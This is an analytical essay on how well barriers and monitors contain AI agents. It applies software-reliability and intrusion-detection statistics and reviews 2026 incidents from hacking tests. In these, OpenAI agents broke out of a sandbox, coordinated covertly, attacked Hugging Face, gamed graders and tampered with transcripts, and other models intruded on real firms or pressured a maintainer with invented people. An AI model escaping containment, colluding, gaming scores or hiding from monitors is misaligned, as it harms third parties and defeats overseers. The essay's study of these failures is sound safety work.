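Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study software reliability, showed how quickly testing runs out as the demands rise. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for some time without failing and an observer with no prior opinion about its reliability. If the program has run for t₀ hours, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

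t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. Civil aviation standards require fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. For a 50% chance of running a billion more hours without a failure, the program would first have to run a billion hours without one, which would take about 114,000 years. Testing many copies at once would shorten the wait but not reduce the total hours needed.

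The only way around this is to start with good reasons for confidence other than testing. A proof can supply them because it addresses whether a flaw exists at all. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they didn't yet know of any such problem. seL4 is a reasonable candidate for one. Littlewood and Strigini also warned that a proof may contain errors, and that it applies to a formal description of a product, which may not match the real product.

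Littlewood and Strigini suggested that a cautious assessor could assume the system fails whenever one of the proof's assumptions is false. By that standard, someone who is 95% sure that seL4's assumptions hold on a particular server cannot claim a risk of failure below 5%, however good the proof is. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they complained that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Such figures would give a base rate for proofs, which the breach records lack.

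Littlewood and Strigini wrote about accidental failures and stressed that tests predict future behaviour only if the test conditions resemble real use. For a barrier against attackers, therefore, only serious attacks count towards n.

AI makes a large number of serious attempts practical for the first time, since a developer could have a model attack its own enclosure three million times. But copies of one model tend to try the same things, so these attempts might be equivalent to only a few hundred independent ones. The bound for that model would then be nearer 1% than one in a million.

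### Which security claims evidence can refute

A clean record also can't refute the claim that a barrier is insecure. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) argues that a successful attack can show that something is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. If someone claims that attackers will eventually break a barrier, years without a breach don't disprove it, because the attack may still come. Herley reports using a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, which doesn't refute the advice that longer passwords are necessary.

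The opposite claim, that a company's measures are sufficient to keep attackers out, is easier to test because one successful attack disproves it. Security advice therefore tends to accumulate, since new attacks justify adding measures and no event justifies dropping one.

Herley's argument counts against careless versions of the argument from breach records, such as the advice to keep waiting if a system has not failed yet. The claim that a skilled team with full privileges inside any enclosure will get out within six weeks can be proved wrong, because it has a time limit. A published six-week trial with no escape would refute it for the enclosure tested. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples in this way, much as scientific theories do.

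seL4's published assumptions make it unusually suitable for such testing. An attack through faulty hardware would show which assumption had failed and which systems relied on it. When someone breaks a barrier whose makers promised only that it was "secure", it is much harder to tell what else is now in doubt.

### The cost in lost function

Some of these barriers limit what users can do much more than others. A phone in Lockdown Mode can still make calls, send messages and open most websites. An air gap rules out anything that needs a live connection. The helicopter lost almost no function, according to DARPA, whose test pilots noticed no difference in how it flew. The main drawback was the engineering work required. On the quadcopter, the team rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines of code.

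The helicopter did not lose much functionality because most of its software did not have to be trustworthy. The camera program kept its ordinary, flawed Linux system, and only the boundary around it had to be secure. A developer could similarly let an AI write and run programs in a full Linux system on top of a small verified kernel. This would suit tasks such as programming, mathematics and data analysis on files that the developer has copied in.

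The hardware is a bigger obstacle. Large AI models run on graphics processors, which read and write memory directly and need large, complicated drivers, and seL4's proof holds only if such devices can't misbehave. A developer could reduce the problem by running the model on one set of machines and the programs it writes on another, with only text passing between them. The verified barrier would then surround the programs, but the machines running the model would need some other protection.

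Even a perfect kernel would not check the AI's work. The helicopter's designers could use a program to validate the camera's data because they knew what sensible navigation data looked like. A useful AI's output may be 5,000 lines of new code or a design for an experiment, and no simple check can tell whether it is safe to use. seL4's developers say their method works only for properties that separating components can enforce, and becomes less useful when security depends on large trusted components. Whatever reviews the AI's work before anyone uses it would be a large trusted component.

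Whether an air gap is practical also depends on how much work people must check. Suppose an AI behind one produces 1,000 pieces of work a day and a person needs ten minutes to check each. The checking would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A developer that can't afford this will check only a sample or automate the transfer, which restores a connection.

An AI could therefore do a lot of useful work behind barriers much stronger than ordinary sandboxes, at least if it does not need to browse the web or act on outside systems. Such barriers would limit the usefulness of an agent far more if its job is to send email, manage cloud servers or change a company's live code. That agent already has permission to affect the outside world, so a barrier that stopped every harmful action would also stop much of its work.

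## How often intruders are noticed

If a barrier would also block an AI agent's useful work, the developer must rely on noticing harmful actions in time to stop them. Companies have the same task once an intruder gets past their barriers. Records of how well they do this are mainly dwell times, which measure how long intruders went unnoticed, and a few exercises in which red teams tested whether anyone would notice them at all.

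### Mandiant's dwell times

The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that organisations hire to investigate breaches. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for Mandiant's 2025 investigations. Ten years earlier the median was 146 days, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*. The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from *M-Trends 2024*, a summary by Kutscher (2024), the head of Mandiant's consulting business.

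| Year of investigation | Median dwell time | Victim found the intruder itself | Someone else told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 16 days | 37% | 63% |
| 2023 | 10 days | 46% | 54% |
| 2024 | 11 days | 43% | 57% |
| 2025 | 14 days | 52% | 48% |

The last column includes cases where the attackers themselves told the victim, which made up 14% of the total in 2025. In another 34%, an outsider such as the police or a security company told the victim. So even in 2025, the best of the four years, nearly half of the victims learned of the intruder from someone else.

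Two weeks is also a long time compared with what an intruder needs. Kutscher reported that Mandiant's own red teams took five to seven days on average to reach their goals. Some criminals move much faster. In breaches where one group broke in and passed its access to another, the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

Mandiant's cases probably leave out many intrusions that were caught quickly, because a company whose own staff catch an intruder within an hour has little reason to hire outside investigators. The typical dwell time in these cases is therefore probably longer than for intrusions overall.

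### How ransomware shortens the median

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, so the attackers have to announce themselves. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases in 2025, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attackers. Such announcements shorten dwell time: *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) reports that the median in 2024 was five days when the attackers told the victim, ten when the victim found the intruder, and 26 when another outsider told the victim. The five-day figure doesn't show that defenders detected intruders quickly, since the attackers chose when to reveal themselves and had usually finished their work by then.

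A rise in ransomware can therefore lower the median even if detection doesn't improve. Suppose six spies each stay in a network for 100 days and four ransomware groups each announce themselves after five. The median of these ten stays is 100 days. If six more ransomware groups do the same, the median falls to five days, even though each spy still stays for 100.

Thieves who threaten to publish stolen data also have to contact the victim. Attackers told the victim in 14% of cases. According to longform.social, ransomware made up 13% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. If that is right, ransomware groups account for only about six of those 14 percentage points, and other extortionists probably account for most of the rest.

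The security company Sophos also found that intruders were detected sooner on networks its staff were already watching. When a victim called Sophos in after an attack, the median time to detection was four days for ransomware and 11.5 days for everything else, according to Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Detection at dusk* (2025). On the watched networks, the medians were three days and one day. Ransomware may have the longer median there because an intruder caught on the first day has no time to deploy it. Customers who pay for constant watching may also be more careful in other ways, but a fall from 11.5 days to one is large enough to suggest that the watching itself helps.

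### The intruders nobody found

Dwell time can be measured only for intrusions that someone discovers. This matters more than the bias from ransomware, because the intruders missing from the data are the ones who hid best.

Suppose 100 intruders break into various companies, and defenders eventually find 60 of them after a median of 14 days. If the other 40 stay longer than any of those 60, the median for all 100 is roughly the 50th-shortest stay. Only ten of the 60 known intruders stayed longer than that, so the true median could be many times the published 14 days. If defenders find fewer than half of the intruders, the typical intruder is never found and there is no finite median.

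A higher median can be a good sign. Mandiant counts cases by the year of the investigation, so uncovering an intruder who has been hiding for a year raises the median for the year of the discovery. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and to North Koreans who got remote jobs under false identities, each of which had a median of 122 days. The share of victims who found the intruder themselves also rose that year, so some of the increase may reflect better searching.

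Investigators can also find it hard to date an intrusion they have discovered, because the logs that would show how and when the intruder got in are often gone. Companies commonly keep activity logs for only 90 days, but in cases involving a spying program called BRICKSTORM, intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days.

### SolarWinds and the CISA exercise

Thousands of organisations used software from SolarWinds, an American company, to manage their networks. Intruders whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence had access to the company's systems by September 2019. From March 2020, SolarWinds unknowingly sent out updates that contained a hidden way in, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The operation came to light only in December 2020, when FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, was investigating a theft from its own network. US officials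 counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the intruders had gone on to exploit.

More customers meant more chances of discovery. If each of 18,000 customers had an independent 0.1% chance of exposing the operation over nine months, the first exposure would have come after about two weeks on average. It took nine months, so the customers' chances were either far lower or strongly correlated. They had all received the same update from a supplier they trusted, and whatever hid it from one customer's defences was likely to hide it from another's. The shared update also helped the defenders eventually, since a single discovery exposed the operation everywhere. A developer that runs thousands of copies of one model under one monitor should expect both effects.

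The other long intrusion was an exercise in which CISA's red team, imitating a hostile state, began attacking a US federal agency without warning in early 2023. CISA (2024), in an advisory published on 11 July, explains that such exercises measure how long a real intruder could stay. SecurityWeek reported that when CISA told the agency's security centre about the intrusion after five months, the centre had not noticed it. By then the team had reached some of the agency's most sensitive servers, none of which had noticeable extra protection, and had got into a partner organisation. ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* lists weak firewalls and poor separation between parts of the network among the causes.

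Five months is a minimum, because CISA ended the exercise before the agency discovered anything. One exercise also can't show how often agencies miss intruders. But red teams are the only intruders who always report themselves, so their exercises could supply the figure that Mandiant's series lacks. If CISA published the outcome of every such exercise, including those in which the defenders caught the red team, readers could calculate what share of the red teams were detected.

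### Axelsson's base-rate argument

Defenders could catch more intruders by raising an alarm at anything slightly odd, but then most alarms would be false. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) showed how severe this problem becomes when intrusions are rare.

His argument carries over directly to AI. Call each session of an agent working on a task a run, and call a run hostile if the agent tries to do harm or break out. Suppose that one run in 10,000 is hostile, and that a monitor catches 99% of hostile runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million runs:

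- 100 runs are hostile, and the monitor flags 99 of them.
- 999,900 runs are harmless, and the monitor flags 9,999 of them.

The monitor raises 10,098 alarms, of which 99, or about one in 100, are real. Many people expect 99% of a 99% accurate monitor's alarms to be real because they ignore how rare hostile runs are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

In general, if h is the share of runs that are hostile, d is the share of hostile runs that the monitor catches and f is the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are real is

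h × d / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

Because h is tiny, f matters far more than d. A monitor that caught all 100 hostile runs would still be right only about 1% of the time. Fewer false alarms make a large difference:

| Harmless runs wrongly flagged | False alarms per million runs | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
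| 0.01% | about 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 99 | 91% |

If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, a false-alarm rate of 1% means almost 1,700 hours of work per million runs, and a rate of 0.01% means about 17 hours.

Axelsson's own example was a small office network that recorded 100,000 events a day, of which two were intrusions. A detector that caught both and wrongly flagged one event in 100,000 would raise about three alarms a day, two of them real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. He chose these numbers as reasonable assumptions because hardly any data on attempted intrusions existed.

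The argument also depends on how people react to false alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. By that standard, most would distrust even a monitor with a 0.01% false-alarm rate. Erbacher and colleagues (2022) revisited the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and recommended studying false alarms as closely as real ones.

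### Ways to live with false alarms

A second check can provide much of the benefit of a better monitor. If another monitor with the same error rates examined the 10,098 alarms, it would keep 98 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so about half of the remaining alarms would be real. As with other layers, this works only if the two monitors make different mistakes, and two copies of one AI model may make the same ones.

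*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting before acting on an alarm. Waiting can help because a second alarm about the same user is much stronger evidence than the first, if harmless users rarely set off two. But it also gives a real intruder more time, which makes the policy riskier against intruders who work quickly.

Automatic responses avoid the problem of tired staff. If a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate ended every run it flagged, a developer would lose about 1% of its harmless runs, which it could usually repeat. Few companies could cut off their employees or customers this way. Someone would still have to work out which alarms were real, because 99 hostile runs would mean something was badly wrong with the model, but they could do that after the runs had stopped.

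The share of hostile runs also varies by setting. If one run in 100 is hostile, half of the example monitor's alarms are correct, instead of 1%. The share is probably higher in tests of hacking ability, because they reward persistence in getting around obstacles. An alarm during such a test deserves much more weight than the same alarm from an agent editing spreadsheets.

### OpenAI's alerts

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The company's incident report, published in August, gives a timeline of what OpenAI noticed beforehand.

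| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent communicating in an unintended way, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of incident response still did not grasp the significance in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported suspicious activity on the research network | Staff traced it to a test of hacking ability and advised that the test did not need to stop |
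| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service | Staff found a serious compromise, took the service offline and made repairs; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool reported unusual account activity | Staff began to stop the test about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Staff found evidence that linked the agents to the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI told Hugging Face and began containment |

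The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, after the first three of these warnings. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing the signs and failing to act on them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also focuses on the response.

Agents first gained administrator access to the internal service on 26 June, and the alert came the next day, far sooner than the 14-day median dwell time that Mandiant reports. But OpenAI did not understand how far the agents had gone until 20 July, more than three weeks later. Dwell time covers only the period before discovery, so a short one can mean little if the people who see the alert misjudge it.

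Axelsson's argument does not obviously explain the misjudgement. The alerts in June and July were real, and on 27 June the staff traced their alert to the right test. They seem to have treated odd behaviour in a hacking test as acceptable. After the July alert they repaired the software but let the same kind of test resume, and agents were on the internet again early on 8 July. Many false alarms might still have made the staff less cautious, but outsiders would need to know how many harmless alerts the staff handled in the same weeks to judge that.

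The account of the early warnings also relies on OpenAI's own statements. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research analysed the incident independently, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

On 19 July staff responded quickly by the standards of company security, but too slowly to protect stored secrets. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43 agents read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. A team that reacted within two and a half hours of the alert could have kept the agents from reading those secrets.

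OpenAI has since connected its monitors to a system meant to notify staff within 30 minutes. If the teams it pages cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the decision of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The rule will be harder to follow if false alarms are common, because every doubtful flag now interrupts someone's work.

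OpenAI also claims that its current monitor, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is plausible but weak evidence, because OpenAI built the current version knowing what had happened. The claim also doesn't cover how many harmless runs the monitor flags, which is just as important, because a monitor that flagged every run would have caught the incident too.

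### Anthropic's dismissed flags

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that human reviewers dismissed some automated flags as false positives. The flags concerned faulty training environments (the tasks on which a model practises), such as ones a model could pass by cheating. Anthropic thinks such faults contribute heavily to bad behaviour in models, so the dismissals mattered. But the flags did not concern hostile runs, so the dismissals are not examples of reviewers letting an intruder through.

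The base-rate argument also explains this case poorly. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments in the spring, it flagged more than 10% of them and reinstated them only after repairs. If one environment in ten is faulty, about 92% of the flags from a monitor with the error rates in the worked example would be correct. Reviewers would have good reason to distrust the monitor only if it made far more mistakes than that. Anthropic instead describes pressure from producing new environments faster than its systems could vet them. People who are short of time may dismiss flags even when most of them are correct.

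Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents during tests of their hacking ability. The earliest, in April 2026, went undetected for roughly three months, according to a congressional letter from Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began to review its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. This is close to the category of breach in Mandiant's reports where an outsider told the victim.

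The delay occurred because Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally only had automated systems review a sample of the records afterwards. If the sample were 5% of runs and the review caught 99% of the hostile runs in it, the chance of catching a given hostile run would be only about 5%, and the chance of catching at least one of three would be about 14%, because most runs would never be reviewed.

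Such gaps in coverage are common. Mandiant found intruders hiding in network devices that cannot run detection software. OpenAI had monitored its models' reasoning mostly in internal programming work and much less in research. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a different Anthropic safeguard that did not run on some traffic for eleven months. Developers usually report how well a monitor performs on the runs it examines, but the share of all runs it examines can matter more.

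Anthropic has added a monitor that runs during hacking tests. When it detects unexpected internet access or an attempt to escape, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This removes most of the delay that dwell time measures, but only for attempts the monitor recognises.

### Recorded actions and readable reasoning

A company usually learns about a human intruder from scattered traces, some of which the intruder may have deleted. An AI developer can record every command an agent gives and store the record where the agent cannot access it. The developer can also read much of the reasoning the agent writes down as it works.

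Anthropic had kept records of old runs, so it could go back through them once it knew what to look for, whereas many companies that discover a long intrusion find that their logs have expired. OpenAI similarly used its models' written reasoning to trace how the behaviour had developed during training. Its models had sometimes tried to mislead the automated graders that marked their work, but they were very open about this in their reasoning, and none of the attempts OpenAI examined changed the records its monitors see.

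Readable reasoning shows what a model believes, but the belief may be wrong. Rep. Casar's office quotes Anthropic's account of a model that recognised its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation." Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model meant no harm. To see the danger, a monitor would also have to know that the test involved real systems.

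Written reasoning may also become less informative. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the reasoning in a fraction of its runs. It tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its thinking. OpenAI reported lower monitorability (how well others can judge what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions) for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic expects monitoring to get harder as models advance, and it reported in its alignment assessment that pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

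An AI developer has much better information than a company looking for a human intruder, but in 2026 developers often failed to use it. Better records help only if a person or program examines them in time to act, and if the people on call are willing to stop a run that may turn out to be harmless.

A developer could measure this with an exercise like CISA's. It would place known hostile runs among the ordinary ones, on systems where they could do no damage, without telling the staff on call. It would then count how many of the hostile runs the staff stopped, how long they took to stop them, and how many harmless runs they also stopped. If the staff stopped every one of 300 planted runs in time, the developer could use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of missed runs is below 1%. That conclusion would apply only to hostile runs that resembled the planted ones.

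## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents belong to the first, small record of breaches carried out by AI agents. All the cases come from tests of hacking ability, in which a tester asks an agent to break into a practice target, usually to retrieve secret data. The failure was that agents told to attack a practice target went on to attack real people and organisations. In the best documented cases, the testers had also switched off the classifiers that protect released models (filters that block dangerous requests and actions), because they wanted to measure everything a model could do.

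Only OpenAI's agents escaped in the strict sense of breaking through a barrier. In the other cases the internet connection was already open.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI began a round of a test called ExploitGym that launched tens of thousands of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could get passing scores on tasks they could not solve.

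The agents had no direct internet connection. According to OpenAI, they got out through previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face using login details that people had left exposed on the internet and flaws in the company's own systems. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. OpenAI (2026) also found that they used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services.

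Faulty tasks played a large part. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to take part the longer OpenAI let them work.

METR based its figures on six days at OpenAI's offices, the messages, and about 1,300 transcripts (records of single runs). The investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were inaccurate about some of what happened in the run, because the agent it recorded had tampered with the transcript. METR describes the tampering as small in scale, but it appears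 to conflict with OpenAI's statement that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its monitors use.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude, the company's model, could have reached the internet. Claude got into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs, the earliest of which was in April.

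Four of the six runs hit the same company, whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. The model, Opus 4.7, took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One was at a security company, and Mythos 5 then entered that company's infrastructure. In the last run, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed anything.

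The models had internet access during the tests, although Anthropic had told them in its prompts that they did not. They had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the Israeli company that supplied the tests. Neither company knew that Irregular's environments were open to the internet.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6, happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. The first search missed it because Anthropic did not realise that those runs had internet access too. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts, most of them not from hacking tests, found nothing else as severe.

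Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. It now thinks the models acted recklessly and interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let them continue. To check this, its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and added clearer signs that the setting was real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

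### Other developers at Irregular

ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Meta and OpenAI also said their agents had reached the internet from Irregular's environment. ComplexDiscovery reports that OpenAI disclosed its case on 4 August, and that an Irregular spokesperson attributed Meta's case to the issue Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all of its customers' later disclosures to the test whose company name matched a real domain. Models from several developers attacked that domain, which lacked several common security measures. Irregular had checked the name when it built the test but missed the match. Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations but does not give the counts behind that figure.

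It is less clear whether any of Google's agents left their test environments. ITPro notes that Irregular lists Google as a customer, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) names Google among the companies that have reported agents going rogue. These facts don't establish a date, a number of runs or a cause, so we cannot yet count a Google case.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

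The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no real-world harm, though it says only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported the case on 4 August, the day OpenAI disclosed its incident at Irregular.

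AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. None of them tried to break out of the sandbox that separated them from AISI's systems. Some went out of bounds after wrong instructions led them to believe that they could not solve the challenge otherwise, but others did so with correct instructions.

### From one in 47,000 to one in twelve

The same few months of incidents give very different failure rates:

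| What is counted | Failures | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's incidents, first search | 3 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,002 |
| Anthropic's harmful runs, first search | 6 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,501 |
| Anthropic's incidents, wider search | 4 | about 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| OpenAI's agents that attacked Hugging Face | about 700 | tens of thousands of agents | between 1 in 30 and 1 in 140 |
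| AISI's runs, all models | 10 | 122 runs | 1 in 12 (8%) |
| AISI's runs, Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |
| AISI's runs, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 35 runs | 1 in 35 |

These rates are uncertain because they are based on few incidents. If runs are independent, three incidents in 141,006 runs give a 95% interval of about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000 for the true rate. For AISI's ten runs, the interval is about 4% to 15%. The other five models in AISI's test had no such incidents in 44 runs, so their true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

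Per run, AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in internet access. All of AISI's runs had open access, while Anthropic's figure covers a broad mix of hacking tests, and Anthropic says most of its test environments have no internet connection. Its July report does not give the number of runs that had a working one. If only 1,000 did, the six harmful runs would be 0.6% of those, and AISI's rate would be about 14 times Anthropic's. BTW Media similarly objects to using 141,006 as a denominator, because the runs differed in model, test, configuration and opportunity.

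The definition of failure explains more of the gap than the missing classifiers, which were switched off both in AISI's runs and in the runs behind Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic counted only runs that got into a real organisation's systems. AISI counted any unauthorised action against real people or organisations, including failed attempts, so by Anthropic's standard AISI's total would be well below ten and might be zero.

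The rate of harmful runs is roughly the chance that a run offers an opening and a reason to use it, multiplied by the chance that the agent then uses it. Anthropic estimated the second number by building a simulated test that could only be solved by going out of bounds. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. At 80%, one such opening in every 19,000 runs would produce the rate in Anthropic's records. That rate is therefore low much more because openings are rare than because the models hold back.

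Instructions can greatly change the second number. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's models were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers get. Siren, a November study in which Anthropic put agents in deliberately flawed sandboxes, also found large differences between models and between instructions. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) notes that Anthropic does not offer the study's rates as estimates of behaviour in real use.

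None of these figures is a base rate for how often a capable AI gets out of a sealed environment. Anthropic's rate depends on how often people accidentally leave an opening, and OpenAI's agents created their own openings.

### One failure or 700

The Hugging Face attack involved 700 agents and can count as one failure or 700, depending on the question. In an estimate of how often the barrier fails, it should count as one, because the agents shared what they found and most did not have to find their own way out. METR concluded that the agents achieved things together that none could have managed alone.

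Counting the agents separately would also give a false impression of precision. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, 700 attackers would be 2.3% of them, and the standard formula would give a 95% interval of about 2.2% to 2.5%. But that formula assumes independent attempts, and these agents shared one way out. If such a way out turned up in only one of every 100 rounds of that size, and 700 agents then used it, the long-run average would be about one agent in 4,300. A single bad round is not enough to tell whether the barrier fails that rarely or every time.

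The count of 700 matters for judging the agents' behaviour and the work of stopping them. About 58% of the agents that used the message board joined the attack, many after recognising that it was outside their task. One faulty agent therefore can't explain the incident. The agents were also reading the same messages, so their choices were not independent.

Between 26 June and 13 July, OpenAI's agents exploited at least four previously unknown flaws in the package service alone. Agents got out of their test environment again the day after OpenAI resumed testing with the repaired service, which fits the view that ordinary software has many flaws.

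Anthropic's cases raise the same problem on a smaller scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes them as one problem in the supply of tests rather than four independent model failures. If the cases at Irregular count as one event, the public record contains three events: OpenAI's, Irregular's and AISI's.

### Open connections and new flaws

The causes are easier to compare if the way out of the test environment is separated from the way into someone else's systems.

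| Event | Way out | Way in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Newly found flaws | Exposed login details and newly found flaws |
| Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI at Irregular | Internet access left on by mistake | Mostly weak passwords and other basic weaknesses |
| AISI | Internet access allowed on purpose | The most serious attempts failed |

One of the three events began with new flaws. With so few events, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 1% to 91%. Counting agents instead of events would raise the share to about 98%, because about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked after others had broken out through new flaws, compared with seven of Anthropic's runs and ten of AISI's.

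Human testers at Positive Technologies needed zero-days to get into only 14% of companies in 2019, and weak passwords were the main problem. The 2026 incidents are too few to show that AI agents differ, but they suggest that agents also use an easy route when there is one. Anthropic's models got into real companies by basic methods and found no complex flaws. Even OpenAI's agents relied heavily on login details that people had left in public. When they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, they used a published Linux flaw that the company had not yet fixed there.

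Because the test environments at Irregular and AISI had open connections, those incidents give little evidence of whether the same models could or would have broken out of a sealed environment. OpenAI's agents did break out of one, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in that attack, was also among the models that AISI tested with internet access.

### Is carelessness the exception?

Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. In its August account of its new safeguards, it admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. The remedies are ordinary engineering: checking that a sandbox is sealed before using it, telling the model which systems it may attack, and watching the run as it happens. AISI already had finely tuned network controls in all its other evaluations.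 Irregular thinks better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind, but warns that this may stop being true as models improve.

The organisations that skipped known precautions were among those most likely to get the basics right. Anthropic is one of the leading AI developers, Irregular's business is testing the security of AI models, and AISI exists to find dangers like these. This is a difficulty for the view that the incidents happened because people skipped precautions and should become rare once people take them.

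The reasons they give are also common. Two companies misunderstood each other about a setting. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Axios reported that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. Fixing one setting leaves the deadlines and misunderstandings in place, and they can cause a different mistake in the next environment.

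A base rate of breaches already includes careless failures like these. Most of the companies that penetration testers broke into could have kept them out by using better passwords and installing software updates promptly, but they still count as breached. A developer that wants to exclude careless failures from its estimate has to show that its own environments are free of them. Until their review in July, Anthropic and Irregular would both have said that their environments had no internet access.

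Nobody has published how many organisations ran similar tests without trouble, which is an important gap in the evidence. The public cases come from organisations that looked for incidents and chose to report them. Most came to light within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, probably mainly because more organisations started looking. According to The Decoder, METR had meanwhile documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, so the published cases are only part of the total.

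The hopeful reading is probably right about the particular mistakes of 2026, because it is easy to test whether a sandbox can reach the internet and these organisations now have good reason to do so. But it is safer to assume carelessness in the next environment, where the mistakes will be ones that nobody has thought to check for.

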